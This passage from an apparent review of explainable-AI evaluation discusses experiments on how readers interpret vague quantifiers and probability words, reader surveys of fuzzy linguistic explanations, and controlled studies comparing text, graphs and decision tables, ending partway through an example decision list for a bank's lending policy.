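A simulated user is a program that applies a rule such as "if age is above 30" correctly every time. Human readers may get bored, or let their opinions about who ought to earn more than $50,000 affect their predictions. Testing with a simulated user can therefore show that a sentence contains the information needed to predict the model, but not that a person will extract it.

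Menon and colleagues therefore added two small studies with people. In one, 23 online workers predicted the decisions of models trained on the income data, first without explanations and then with them. This time LIME and Anchors ran on their full budgets. With MaNtLE, the workers' predictions improved in 46 per cent of cases and got worse in 19 per cent. With the other two methods, predictions got worse more often than they improved (31 against 19 per cent for Anchors, and 38 against 15 per cent for LIME). In the other study, 25 people rated their overall preference for MaNtLE's sentences at an average of 3.44 out of 5, against 2.16 for LIME's scores.

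This is encouraging for verbal explanations, but the groups were small and the two kinds of explanation differed in several ways. MaNtLE's sentences cover a group of cases, while LIME's scores explain single decisions, so the readers may have benefited more from the wider scope than from the prose.

In a pilot, workers had trouble interpreting vague terms such as "seldom" and "certainly", so Menon and colleagues replaced them with numerical confidence values before the main test.

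## Language experiments: how people read words such as "many" and "most"

The workers in that pilot knew the words "seldom" and "certainly", but not which numbers the program assigned to them. Similarly, a bank's customer knows the phrase "high income", but not which incomes the bank's system counts as high. Only experiments can establish whether a word has the same meaning in a system as it has for the system's readers (cointension). Linguists and psychologists have run some good experiments on "few", "many" and "most".

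### Where a word starts to apply

In one common experiment, a participant reads a sentence such as "Most of the gleerbs are fizzda", presses a key, and reads a second sentence, such as "20% of the gleerbs are fizzda". The participant then judges whether the first sentence is true. In *Most, but not more than half, is proportion-dependent*, Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues used invented nouns and adjectives so that what participants knew about real groups, such as students or voters, couldn't affect how they read "many". They stated the proportion as a percentage so that participants didn't have to estimate it. Each participant judged 250 pairs of sentences, 50 for each of five expressions, with percentages from 1 to 99, excluding 50.

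Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues (2024), in *Most quantifiers have many meanings*, described each person's answers for each expression with a curve:

P("true") = γ + (1 − 2γ) / (1 + exp(−(*c* − *t*) / *v*))

Here *c* is the percentage on the screen and *t* is the person's *threshold*, the percentage at which she accepts the sentence half the time. The number *v* measures vagueness. The larger it is, the more gradually her answers change from "false" to "true" around the threshold. The rate of slips, such as pressing the wrong key, is γ, which is the same at every percentage. For "few" and "fewer than half", which are true *below* a threshold, the researchers flipped the answers before fitting the curve.

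The researchers recruited 90 native English speakers online and kept the data from 71. Most of the others had answered too fast to have read the sentences, or had accepted "many" less often as the percentage rose.

| Expression | Average threshold | Standard deviation between people | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| few (true below) | 39.7% | 7.3 points | 6.2% |
| many | 43.9% | 9.4 points | 4.8% |
| fewer than half (true below) | 49.4% | 2.7 points | 7.4% |
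| more than half | 50.1% | 1.2 points | 4.2% |
| most | 52.9% | 5.6 points | 4.7% |

Nearly everyone puts the threshold for "more than half" at the same point, so a lender can use exact phrases like this instead of figures without being misunderstood.

People also made more mistakes with "few" and "fewer than half" than with their positive counterparts. Other researchers have found the same effect in German and Dutch. This is a problem for refusal letters, because "few of your payments arrived on time" is a natural way to give the reason.

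### Sure of themselves, but not in agreement

Individual readers were typically unsure over only a narrow range. Going by the average values of *v*, a typical participant went from accepting "many" 5 per cent of the time to accepting it 95 per cent of the time within about 11 percentage points. For "most", the range was only about 5 points. These figures ignore slips, and the vagueness estimates may be too low because, according to the paper, the model does not separate vagueness well from other things. For "many" in particular, the disagreement between people was larger than most individuals' own uncertainty.

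A cluster analysis sorted the participants into four groups by their thresholds:

| Group | People | "few" below | "many" from | "most" from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 34.5% | 21.5% | 55.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 36.5% | 53.7% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 25 | 36.2% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 30 | 44.6% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

The analysis was exploratory and two of the groups are tiny, so the exact number of groups doesn't mean much. But the pattern is a problem for deriving one vague word from another. For a typical member of group 1, 30 per cent is both "few" and "many", while for a typical member of group 2, 45 per cent is neither. Boffa and Ciucci treat "many" as "not small", which is close to treating it as "not few". That would fit the 55 people in groups 3 and 4, whose thresholds for the two words nearly coincide, but not the other 16.

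### "Most" and "more than half"

Logicians have traditionally treated "most" as equivalent to "more than half". The linguist Martin Hackl argued in 2009 that the two are true in the same situations but that people check them differently. In his account, people decide whether most students passed an exam by comparing those who passed with those who failed. For "more than half", they compare those who passed with half of the total. Participants in Hackl's experiment were about equally fast and accurate overall with the two expressions. He took this as evidence that they considered the expressions equivalent.

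In a 2016 study of a large collection of texts, the linguist Stephanie Solt found that writers preferred "most" for higher proportions and "more than half" for those just above 50 per cent. "Most of the American population is female" sounds wrong, but "more than half" would be fine. Solt's explanation is that "most" is used for rough comparisons, so it suggests a clear majority.

The gleerb experiment bears on this dispute because readers who have an exact percentage don't need a rough comparison. Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues analysed it in *Uncovering the Structure of Semantic Representations Using a Computational Model of Decision-Making* (2023), using a model that also accounts for response times. Fixing the thresholds for "more than half" and "fewer than half" at exactly 50 per cent gave a better model for 57 of 72 participants. Fixing "most" at 50 per cent as well did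 so for only 41. So some people read "most" as a simple majority, while others require a larger share. Participants also took longer over "most" when the percentage was near 50, but not over "more than half".

(The 2024 results come from the same experiment. They are a second analysis of one set of people, not an independent confirmation.)

People might accept a word for a percentage at which they would not choose it themselves. Ramotowska and colleagues describe an experiment from 2018 in which people picked the quantifier that best fitted a scene. They used "most" for proportions between 40 and 100 per cent, and most often at around 70. A reader who learns that "most" members of a community like sport may therefore picture about 70 per cent, even if she would accept the word at 55.

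### The formal curves beside the measured ones

A larger and more recent experiment allows a second comparison. In *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, Sarafoglou, Haaf, Szymanik and their colleagues (2026) gave 178 people a similar task with sentences about coloured dots. They define the threshold as the percentage at which acceptance *begins* to rise, which corresponds to the point where a formal curve leaves zero. The thresholds in the 2024 paper correspond instead to the point where the curve reaches one half.

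| | "many" | "most" |
|---|---|---|
| Formal curve leaves 0 | 7.5% | 83% |
| People begin to accept (Sarafoglou and colleagues) | 40% | 51% |
| Formal curve reaches one half | 17% | 89% |
| People accept half the time (Ramotowska and colleagues, 2024) | 44% | 53% |

The formal "most" is too strict by 32 to 37 percentage points, and the formal "many" is too lenient by 27 to 33. The two words are 9 points apart for the average participant but more than 70 points apart on the formal curves.

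Differences between readers can't explain this gap. Even the strictest group accepts "most" from about 62 per cent, 21 points below the point where the formal curve rises above zero. At 70 per cent, where people most readily choose the word, its formal truth degree is 0. Only the six people in group 1 come close to the formal definition of "many".

Suppose a borrower has paid 48 of 60 instalments (80 per cent) on time. A bank that used the formal curve could write, "We refused you because you did not make most of your payments on time." This is correct within the model. The bank has the right records and a very strict standard, but she will probably conclude that it has mixed up her records and send in her account statements. A complaints officer who saw only the letter would think she had paid at most about half of her instalments on time.

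With the thresholds used in the sports news example, the average reader would call the stated reason false whenever a rejected group's share is between about 53 and 87 per cent. "Many" misleads readers about acceptances instead. The scheme requires only 21 per cent, but a reader told that "many" members like sport will tend to assume at least twice that share.

A truth degree is not a rate of agreement, so a truth degree of one half needn't fall where half the answers are "true". This distinction can defend the formal curves in the middle, but not at 80 per cent, where the fitted curves imply that participants accept "most" about 95 per cent of the time and that their other answers are slips. It is hard to see how a statement that practically everyone accepts could be wholly false.

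A better defence of the curve is that it represents "very big" rather than "most". People might well read "a very big share of your payments" as about 90 per cent, in which case the curve is right and only the label is wrong. However, the threshold experiments didn't include that phrase, and the experiments that Boffa and Ciucci mention concerned adverbs like "very", not whether English speakers say "most" when they mean "a very big share".

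Not all fuzzy definitions have this problem. The alternative curve for "most" from Theerens and colleagues reaches one half at 60 per cent, only about 7 points above the measured average. The curve rises much too gradually to describe any one reader, but it would mislead far fewer people.

### Two weeks later, and with pictures

Measuring readers' thresholds would be of little use if they changed from week to week. In the second experiment of their 2023 paper, Ramotowska and colleagues tested 64 people twice, two weeks apart, and found evidence that average thresholds had stayed the same. People who were strict about "most" the first time also tended to be strict the second time (a correlation of 0.63), and the same was true to a lesser extent for "many" (0.47).

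Sarafoglou and colleagues reanalysed 63 of these people and reported overwhelming evidence that their readings had changed. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier paper, which compared the averages for one parameter at a time. The reanalysis applied a much stricter test: whether every person's threshold, vagueness and slips were all exactly the same in both sessions. It found that no average threshold moved by more than one point. Each person's ranking of the words also held, although this result reversed under one of the alternative statistical assumptions the researchers tried. For someone drafting a standard letter, the average is what matters, and it was steady for at least two weeks.

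Pictures made more difference. The 178 people in the new experiment also judged sentences about displays of 432 dots in two colours. With the dots, the point at which they began to accept "most" fell from 51 to 42 per cent, for "many" from 40 to 26, and even for "more than half" from 50 to 39. Presumably nobody thinks 39 per cent is more than half, so much of the drop must come from difficulty in judging the dots.

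The fall also looks larger than it is, because acceptance rose much more gradually with pictures. The percentage at which people accept the sentence half the time falls only from about 53 to 49 for "most" and from about 42 to 33 for "many" (calculated from the published averages). The two tasks were a week apart, which may also have affected the results. Still, someone who writes a report with both sentences and graphs, like the household energy report that Alonso and Mencar describe, can't assume that readers will apply "many" to a picture as they would to a percentage.

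### Words for probabilities

Explanations of decisions often need words for probability too ("you are unlikely to be able to repay this loan"). The best-known experiments on such words concern the terms used in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which publishes official definitions for them. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66, "unlikely" at most 33 and "very unlikely" at most 10.

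In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed people sentences from one of the panel's reports and asked what probability each conveyed. The answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even when people could consult the official definitions. A 2014 follow-up by Budescu and colleagues, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, found the same pattern.

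This matters most for extreme terms. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 25 per cent when the panel means at most 10, she thinks the event is at least two and a half times as likely as the panel does. Readers make a similar error with "most", giving an emphatic word a less extreme meaning than its official one.

Budescu and colleagues also tried printing the numerical range next to the word. Readers' interpretations then moved closer to the official definitions, and they distinguished the terms more clearly.

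Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested how close a numerical definition has to be to the word it defines. They gave 924 people statements that used the seven probability terms defined in a standard for American intelligence analysts. With no definitions, 32 per cent of readings on average agreed with the standard. With the range in brackets straight after the word, 66 per cent did, which still left about a third outside the official range. A table that people could click to open, or a range that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, did not help substantially. So a bank that defines "high income" on its website has probably not ensured that customers read the term as intended.

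### How designers might close the gap

The most direct remedy is to estimate the curves from the people who will read the explanations, which is feasible. In the 1980s Thomas Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues had people compare probability terms with the coloured areas of spinners, and derived a fuzzy curve for each person and term. The differences between people were large but stable, and the curves predicted their answers in a second task. The typical participant took about 22 minutes to judge the dot sentences for five expressions, which is short enough for a bank to run such a test.

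But a curve averaged over readers mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people, as Ramotowska and colleagues point out. If the curve gives "many" a truth degree of 0.5 at 44 per cent, every reader may find the statement half true, or half may find it plainly true and the other half plainly false. A bank could use a separate curve for each customer, but two people with identical records might then receive different letters.

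In Boffa and Ciucci's model, a new curve also changes the decisions, because the words define the regions. With a curve for "most" fitted to the answers about coloured dots, a truth threshold of 0.8 would accept groups from about 55 per cent instead of 92. A publisher who wants to keep the cut-off at 92 per cent would need another word, and there is none in these experiments. The average thresholds for "few", "many" and "most" all lie between 39 and 53 per cent, so none of these words can mark a cut-off at 70 or 90. "Almost all" might, but the experiments didn't include it. No published study seems to have tested whether explanations with curves estimated this way help people understand a decision model.

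A letter could also state the context explicitly, for example by writing "high for a single person in this town". This should help with adjectives, because it tells the reader what to compare. But the philosopher Paul Égré, whom Ramotowska and colleagues cite, argues that people who agree on the comparison and on what is typical can still apply the word by different criteria. The experiments support him, because with gleerbs there was hardly any context to disagree about, and the group averages for "many" still ranged from 21.5 to 53.7 per cent. However, the experimenters removed the context instead of supplying one, so they didn't test what happens when readers know the typical small, medium and big values. A letter would need three numbers to list these values, and the bank could state the cut-off itself with one.

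Readers can also learn how a system uses these words. Ramotowska and colleagues cite work in which people learned a new criterion for "many" and shifted their reading of "few" to match. A loan officer who reads hundreds of files and gets feedback on them could learn this way, but an applicant who gets one letter has little chance to.

Showing the word and the number together has the best evidence behind it, although the evidence concerns probabilities, not decision regions. This format makes the explanation slightly longer and gives up the claim that readers can do without numbers. The word may still be useful, because an applicant who reads that her repayments are "high (45 per cent of your income)" learns how the bank regards a figure she might not know how to judge. The format would also expose a bad curve before it did any harm, because someone who had to write "most of your payments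 (at least 92 per cent)" would probably notice that "most" was the wrong word.

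## Surveys and ratings: what readers say about verbal explanations

Researchers have asked readers for their opinions about several kinds of verbal explanation. A bank, for example, could show some customers both "high repayments" and "high repayments (45 per cent of your income)" and ask which they prefer. Such surveys are inexpensive, and they bring out complaints about wording that a computer test would miss. They also show whether people would put up with the text at all.

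Readers' opinions of an explanation are weak evidence that they understand it, though. The applicant with 2,900 euros who wrongly expects a loan might sincerely rate the bank's sentence five out of five for clarity. To discover her mistake, researchers would have to ask her a question with a right answer.

### Do people want a text?

Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, ran a web survey about a program that classifies leaves with fuzzy rules. They hypothesized that users understand a decision more easily when they get a written explanation of how the rules produced it, and they report that the survey supported this.

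This is close to the general claim for verbal explanations, so the result is encouraging. But an expert wrote the text by hand, following guidelines for text-generating programs. A human writer can notice and fix an awkward sentence, so the survey shows at best what a good text can do. The hypothesis also compares having a text with having none, so even if it is true, readers may have benefited from the extra information rather than the prose. A table of the same rules might have worked as well.

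In *Natural Language Generation of Explanations of Fuzzy Inference Decisions* (2019), Ismaïl Baaj and Jean-Philippe Poli evaluated program-written explanations. According to a summary by Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues in *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* (2022), the explanations seemed rather satisfactory and convincing, but too repetitive for a general audience. The repetition is fairly easy to fix. "Convincing" here means that the explanations seemed plausible, not that they faithfully described how the system reached its decisions.

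*How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules* (Kaczmarek-Majer, Daňková and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent pilot study on monitoring bipolar disorder and depression. The system looks for links between the sound of patients' speech and their mental state, and expresses these links in vague terms. Of the respondents, 75 per cent agreed that the interpretations addressed important aspects of the clinical problem, and 91.7 per cent agreed that additional interpretations would help psychiatrists in daily care. They were more critical of the interpretations' clarity and of the evidence for them.

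So the respondents liked the general idea better than the wording they were shown. It is also easy to agree that more interpretation "would help", and a psychiatrist might say the same about a chart. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues conclude that their interpretations would benefit both clinicians and patients, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from respondents' predictions. *PLENARY* (2022), an earlier paper from this line of work, claimed that translating SHAP explanations into fuzzy summaries significantly improves understanding. The complaints about clarity in the pilot suggest that it was still unclear whether they do.

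### Vague words against numbers

Stepin and colleagues asked readers to rate vague and precise explanations of the same decisions. Their model sorts beers into eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength. For each beer, they generated counterfactual explanations of what would have made it a different style, using three methods. These are the results for a Belgian strong ale that the reader might have expected to be a stout:

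- *Short and vague:* it would be a stout if its colour were black.
- *Long and vague:* it would be a stout if its bitterness were low or low-medium, its colour black, and its strength anywhere from standard to very high.
- *With numbers:* it would be a stout if its colour were darker (30.501) and its strength smaller (0.078).

In the first survey, 18 people rated all three versions for five beers on seven-point scales. All but one had a master's degree or a doctorate, and 12 had expertise in explainable AI. They found the questionnaire long, so the second survey asked only about trustworthiness and satisfaction, on five-point scales. It had 60 participants, and each of them saw explanations from only one method. The average ratings were:

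| | Short and vague | Long and vague | With numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey (out of 7) | | | |
| Informative | 4.64 | 5.09 | 4.94 |
| Trustworthy | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.87 |
| Accurate | 4.56 | 4.51 | 5.02 |
| Relevant | 4.76 | 4.21 | 5.10 |
| Readable | 5.70 | 4.21 | 5.67 |
| Second survey (out of 5) | | | |
| Trustworthy | 3.38 | 3.12 | 3.35 |
| Satisfying | 3.10 | 2.86 | 3.22 |

Short vague sentences and sentences with numbers scored almost the same on readability, while long vague sentences scored much lower. Readers seem to have minded length more than numbers. Most of the other differences are small compared with the spread of individual answers, which had a standard deviation of around 1.2 points in the second survey. These ratings don't show that vague words have an advantage over numbers.

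The version with numbers also contains words, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two. "Darker (30.501)" gives the direction and then the size of the colour change needed, much like a letter that gives both a word and a percentage. People may have rated it well because of the word "darker" and ignored the number.

It also matters that many respondents were experts. In the second survey, 33 of the 57 people who gave their details had a doctorate, and more than half of those who named a field named explainable AI. They are used to reading decimals such as 0.078 for a beer's strength, which most beer drinkers would expect to see as 7.8 per cent. Stepin and colleagues say that their conclusions apply only to the population they studied, and they plan further experiments with lay users. They still suggest that lay audiences may prefer the less complex explanations, which is a reasonable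 guess but extrapolates from experts.

### Predicting the ratings

Stepin and colleagues also wanted to know whether a computer could predict how complex an explanation would seem. They defined a score between 0 and 1, which in their worked examples is

½ × (length in characters / 150) + ½ × (average share of the available terms used)

The length counts only up to 150 characters. The second part is based on the share of each of the three features' vocabulary that appears in the explanation. The short sentence about the stout has 46 characters, which adds 0.153. It uses one of the five colour terms and no terms for the other two features, which adds 0.033, for a total of about 0.19. The long version scores 0.68 and the one with numbers 0.38.

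Across the 15 explanations in the first survey, readers tended to rate those with higher scores as more informative (a rank correlation of 0.55) but less relevant (−0.69) and less readable (−0.87). The score had no clear relation to ratings of trustworthiness or accuracy in the first survey, or to ratings of trustworthiness or satisfaction in the second.

The correlation with readability is less impressive than it looks, since half of the score is sentence length, but it is still useful in practice. A designer who can predict that readers will find a text difficult doesn't need to ask them. The survey can then cover things that no formula can predict, apparently including whether readers trust the explanation.

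Stepin and colleagues suggest using the more informative long explanations for high-stakes decisions. That seems hasty. The long explanations scored 0.15 points out of 7 higher than the numbers on informativeness, and they had the lowest average ratings for trustworthiness and accuracy. For informativeness, readers also rated how complete the explanation seemed to them.

The same problem affects the accuracy ratings. For the Belgian ale, readers gave the version with numbers 5.8 out of 7 and the short sentence 3.9. But whether black colour alone would turn this ale into a stout depends on the model. The brewers' scale behind the words counts any colour value from 29 up as black, so 30.501 is black. If the short sentence is true, the reduction in strength is unnecessary. Rerunning the model with only the colour changed would show whether it is true, but the raters had only the explanations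 and a chart of the beer's values.

Stepin and colleagues also removed every beer that the model had misclassified, to avoid misleading explanations. That makes sense in a study of wording, but the trustworthiness ratings therefore cover only correct decisions. Readers who trust a model's explanations when it is right may trust them just as much when it is wrong. To find out, researchers have to include errors and ask people to spot them, as Fernández, Gámez and colleagues did in *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*.

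### Approving of a sentence for the wrong reason

Another kind of verbal explanation is the *linguistic summary*, a template sentence that states how many things have some property, such as "most new cars are fast". In *Linguistic Summaries as Explanation Mechanism for Classification Problems*, Wrede, Winands and Wilbik used such sentences to explain why a model assigned a flower or a piece of glass to a particular class. Their program describes the item in the words that fit it best and states how many similar items in the data belong to that class. For one flower, the result was "Almost all flowers with a small petal length are Iris Setosa."

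When a verbal explanation supports a decision by citing a pattern in the data, readers can't tell from the explanation whether the model used that pattern.

Wrede and colleagues interviewed nine AI specialists aged 22 to 31. After an introduction to fuzzy sets, the participants saw the quantifiers in order of strength but without the percentages behind them. They rated the sentences on five-point scales. Average scores for understandability ranged from 3.77 to 4.55, and the sentence about Iris Setosa scored highest. The pair of sentences that used "at least half" and "quite some" scored only 3.11 for usefulness. One participant said that a summary of around half the data "seems no better than random", although a blind guess among the six types of glass in the data would be right about one time in six.

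For some items, the participants chose between two sentences, each with its truth degree (which the researchers call validity):

- "Almost all flowers with long petal width are Iris Virginica" (0.73)
- "Most of the flowers with long petal width are Iris Virginica" (1)

Six of the nine preferred the second. They said they would rather rely on a more accurate explanation, even with a weaker quantifier.

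However, the two sentences describe the same flowers. In this system, the truth degree of "almost all" rises linearly from 0 at 90 per cent to 1 at 95 per cent, so a degree of 0.73 means a share of about 93.7 per cent. The second sentence is completely true of the same share because "most" needs only 85 per cent of the flowers to be Iris Virginica. It is therefore no more accurate than the first sentence, and it is less informative.

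The preference was even clearer for two sentences about window glass that both used "many". All nine participants chose the one with a truth degree of 0.79 over the one with 0.27, mainly because of these numbers. The truth degree of "many" rises from 0 at 60 per cent to 1 at 65 per cent, so the underlying shares were about 64.0 and 61.4 per cent. The preferred sentence also mentioned more features, which some people liked. But if the participants had seen the percentages, a difference of less than three percentage points would hardly have produced a unanimous vote.

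They seem to have read the truth degree as a measure of how reliable the explanation was. One of them was wary of a validity of 100 per cent because "nothing ever in life is 100% sure". That caution makes sense for probabilities, but it has no bearing on whether 96 per cent counts as "almost all". These were specialists who had just heard an introduction to the subject, and they gave the sentences good marks for understandability despite this apparent misreading. This is a problem for Boffa and Ciucci's scheme, which is meant for lay readers and includes truth degrees in its full explanations.

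Participants complained that words such as "many" didn't make clear how much of the data a sentence covered, and two of them proposed writing "about 60%" instead. Wrede and colleagues report that the consensus was to use either more precise quantifiers or percentages. Participants disagreed about length: some wanted the ranges of the words spelled out, while others didn't want longer sentences.

Wrede and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they picked the sentences by hand to bring out particular contrasts. In the later roadmap for such summaries, Wilbik nevertheless treats the preference for high truth degrees as a guide for choosing sentences automatically. On its own, this preference would lead a program towards weak quantifiers, because "quite some" is completely true from 45 per cent and so is true whenever "almost all" is. Wilbik also notes a preference for stronger quantifiers,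 which would have the opposite effect, but a program would still need a rule for balancing the two, a problem it could avoid by showing the percentage.

### How doctors give reasons

Opinions are more useful when people know the setting in which the text will appear. Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai, in *From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations*, worked on a tool that Swedish spine clinics use during consultations. It predicts, for example, how likely a patient is to be satisfied a year after surgery, but it does not explain individual predictions. Before writing any explanations, they looked at how doctors and patients explain medical judgements to each other.

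The study covered four dialogues with a total of 88 utterances. Two were found by searching a Norwegian collection of 220 recorded consultations for the word "why", and two came from a Swedish medical textbook. The sample is small, and the textbook dialogues show how doctors ought to talk rather than how they do.

In these dialogues, speakers backed up a judgement with at most three facts and rarely stated the general rule connecting the facts to it. But they often hinted at the rule through their choice of words. One doctor who wanted a lung X-ray said that the patient's oxygen levels were "a bit lower than one would expect". The patient can infer that low oxygen may be a sign of lung disease. Most patients couldn't tell from the measurement alone that the value was too low.

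Berman and colleagues built their explanations on this pattern. A new version of the tool lists up to three factors in the patient's favour and three against, in phrases such as "relatively mild back pain". Users can open the general rule separately ("the less back pain, the higher the calculated probability of a successful outcome"). The tool's model adds up the contributions of the factors, so the rule implied by the wording is always correct. If the tool lists mild pain as a positive factor, the model associates less pain with a better result.

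Berman and colleagues invited five orthopaedic surgeons to try an early prototype. Three came to a workshop and one replied by email. One workshop participant was a co-author of the paper, though she had not helped to develop the prototype or organise the event. The surgeons imagined a patient asking why the computer had given a certain probability, and wrote a brief answer. One wrote that the patient had a 76 per cent chance of being satisfied, "10% worse" than average, and gave the duration of the back pain, other illnesses and age as reasons. This exercise is closer to a test of understanding than a rating is, because a wrong answer would have shown that the surgeon had misread the screen. Berman and colleagues did not score the answers, but they found that the surgeons seemed to have read the phrases as intended.

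In the discussion afterwards, the surgeons wanted positive wording ("the younger the age, the higher..." instead of "the older the age, the lower..."), "is calculated" instead of "is estimated", and the most influential factors first. One noticed that some factors were missing, which turned out to be a bug. Another asked whether the relation between age and satisfaction was really "a curve rather than linear". The model can't represent a relation that rises and then falls, so the explanation let the surgeon see an assumption that might be wrong.

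Two surgeons wondered whether they could tell patients that the prediction was based on people with similar characteristics. The model actually uses data from everyone with the same diagnosis, and the developers added a note to say so. A satisfaction questionnaire would probably not have revealed this confusion.

Berman and colleagues also take it as a good sign that nobody criticised phrases like "relatively mild back pain". This is weak evidence from four surgeons, one of them a co-author. The tool is meant for doctor and patient to use together, but no patients took part in the workshop. In this system, "relatively mild" means milder than the average for past surgical patients with the same diagnosis. If that average were 7 out of 10, a patient who rated her pain 6 would read that it was relatively mild. A surgeon who sees such patients every week might find the phrase natural, while the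 patient might think that nobody had listened to her.

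## Controlled experiments: do people understand decisions better from text?

Researchers can test whether a patient understands a phrase like "relatively mild back pain" by giving her a task that depends on understanding it and comparing her results with those of people who saw a chart, a table or no explanation.

In the most direct task, called *forward simulation*, people predict what the model will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations for 20 test cases and had to say which of two decisions the AI had made in each, so blind guessing would be right half the time. The researchers hid the AI's decisions so that participants couldn't copy them. Participants also rated their own understanding, but the paper treats these ratings as "subjective judgments rather than a demonstrated ability".

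In other experiments, people describe all the cases that get a certain decision, or choose an action themselves. Choosing well is less direct evidence that someone understands a model. The oldest experiments had no decision model, only data that people had to act on.

### Graphs and texts in intensive care

Sensors in a neonatal intensive care unit record each baby's heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood gases, which staff normally see as graphs on a screen. In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) showed 40 doctors and nurses a series of cases, half as graphs and half as text. Two experts had written the texts, which described about 40 minutes of data without interpreting it. For each case, participants were asked to pick the appropriate actions from a list of 18. They chose more of the right actions with text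 than with graphs, and were no slower, but most said they preferred the graphs.

van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, repeated the experiment with 35 staff in Edinburgh, 24 new cases, and texts from a computer program called BT-45 as a third format. Each participant saw eight cases in each format. The score for a case was

(share of the appropriate actions chosen) − (share of the inappropriate actions chosen)

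Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35.

| Format | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Text by experts | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Text by BT-45 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The expert texts' advantage over the graphs is about half a standard deviation. In cases with two appropriate actions, that is roughly one more correct action for every eight babies. A test of all three formats together narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060), but when van der Meulen and colleagues compared the formats in pairs, the expert texts did significantly better than either alternative. A further analysis by case gave a much smaller p-value, but its published degrees of freedom don't fit 24 cases, so it is safer not to rely on it. Twelve of the participants had also taken part in the 2005 experiment, so this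 replication is slightly less independent than it seems.

People decided no better with the computer's texts than with the graphs, so the experts' texts probably helped because of their content rather than because they were prose. The experts left out artefacts, such as a reading that drops to zero because a sensor has fallen off, and mentioned only clear changes. People looking at the graphs had to do this sorting themselves.

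That can't be the whole explanation either, because BT-45 was also designed to identify artefacts and trends. The expert texts were longer and more coherent, and more often discussed related measurements together. In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues (2008) trace many of the problems with BT-45's texts to poor narrative.

The expert texts may have had an advantage over BT-45's, because the three clinicians who wrote them also decided which actions counted as appropriate. A computer scientist checked the texts and asked for changes wherever they seemed to interpret the data, but the writers could still have emphasized the readings that pointed to the actions they had in mind. Having one team write the texts and another set the answers would have avoided this problem.

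However, the staff used graphs every day and had little practice with texts, so the comparison probably somewhat favoured the graphs. With practice, the staff might have done better with BT-45's texts than with the graphs.

### Forecasts for an ice-cream seller

Neonatal staff are trained to read their graphs, but most people who receive an automated decision have no such training. For *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) recruited 442 people through social media to play an online game. The players read weather forecasts for two places over four weeks, decided where to send an ice-cream seller, and stated how confident they were. They won or lost imaginary money depending on their choice, their confidence and the weather.

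Some players saw graphics showing the probabilities of rain and of various temperatures. Others saw computer-generated text, and others saw both.

| Format | Average winnings | Average confidence | Average winnings, women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics | 81 | 78.5% | 61 |
| Text | 101 | 66% | 114 |
| Both | 118 | 83.7% | 118 |

Players given both text and graphics won significantly more than players given graphics alone (p = 0.03). Gkatzia and colleagues also report an improvement of almost 25 per cent for text alone over graphics alone, but they give no p-value, so the improvement may be partly or wholly due to chance. The difference between text alone and both formats was not significant. These results support adding text to a chart more strongly than replacing the chart with text.

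The benefit also seems to have come mostly from women, who did significantly better with text than with graphics, while men had similar scores in all three formats. But Gkatzia and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether the benefit differed between women and men, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that it did.

It is also unclear how well winnings measure understanding. The game drew the weather at random from the forecast probabilities, so a good decision could lose money. Because confidence affected the stakes, less confident players lost less when they were wrong. Players who read only text were the least confident, so some of their advantage over the graphics group could come from caution.

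There were two styles of text. For sunny intervals with a 30 per cent chance of rain, one style followed the guidelines of the World Meteorological Organization and used "rain being possible - less likely than not". The other imitated television forecasters and used "Mainly dry with sunny spells", which doesn't mention rain. Gkatzia and colleagues found no significant difference between the styles. This suggests the exact choice of probability words mattered little in this game, but a player deciding between two places needs only to know which is likely to be drier, while a loan applicant who wants to know whether 2,900 euros is enough needs more precision.

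### Describing a decision region

In both of those tasks, people act on data. Two other experiments from the same period tested whether people could work out what a decision model does, which is closer to the question of how to describe an accept region.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of written if-then rules. Ordinary rules test one quantity at a time, while oblique rules test a weighted sum of several, so they can express diagonal boundaries that ordinary rules have to approximate in steps. When participants used the models to solve problems, they answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats. They also found tables the easiest to use.

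It is easy to see why when the bank's lending policy is laid out as a table:

| Monthly income | Repayments up to 30% | Between 30% and 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 euros or more | accept | refer | reject |
| Between 2,000 and 3,000 | refer | refer | reject |
| 2,000 or less | reject | reject | reject |

With the table, an applicant can find her row and column and read off the answer. The 44-word version of the policy contains the same information, but she has to remember two conditions and check that no other clause applies to her. The table gets unwieldy with more inputs, since ten inputs with three levels each would need 59,049 cells. Still, for a small model, this experiment is evidence against the assumption that sentences serve lay readers best.

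Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, kept to written rules and changed how they fit together. The ordered rules in *ExMo* are an example of a *decision list*, which people have to read from the top. As a list, the bank's policy could look like this:

- IF repayments are 50 per cent or more, THEN reject.
- ELSE IF income is at least 3,000 AND repayments are at most 30 per cent, THEN accept.
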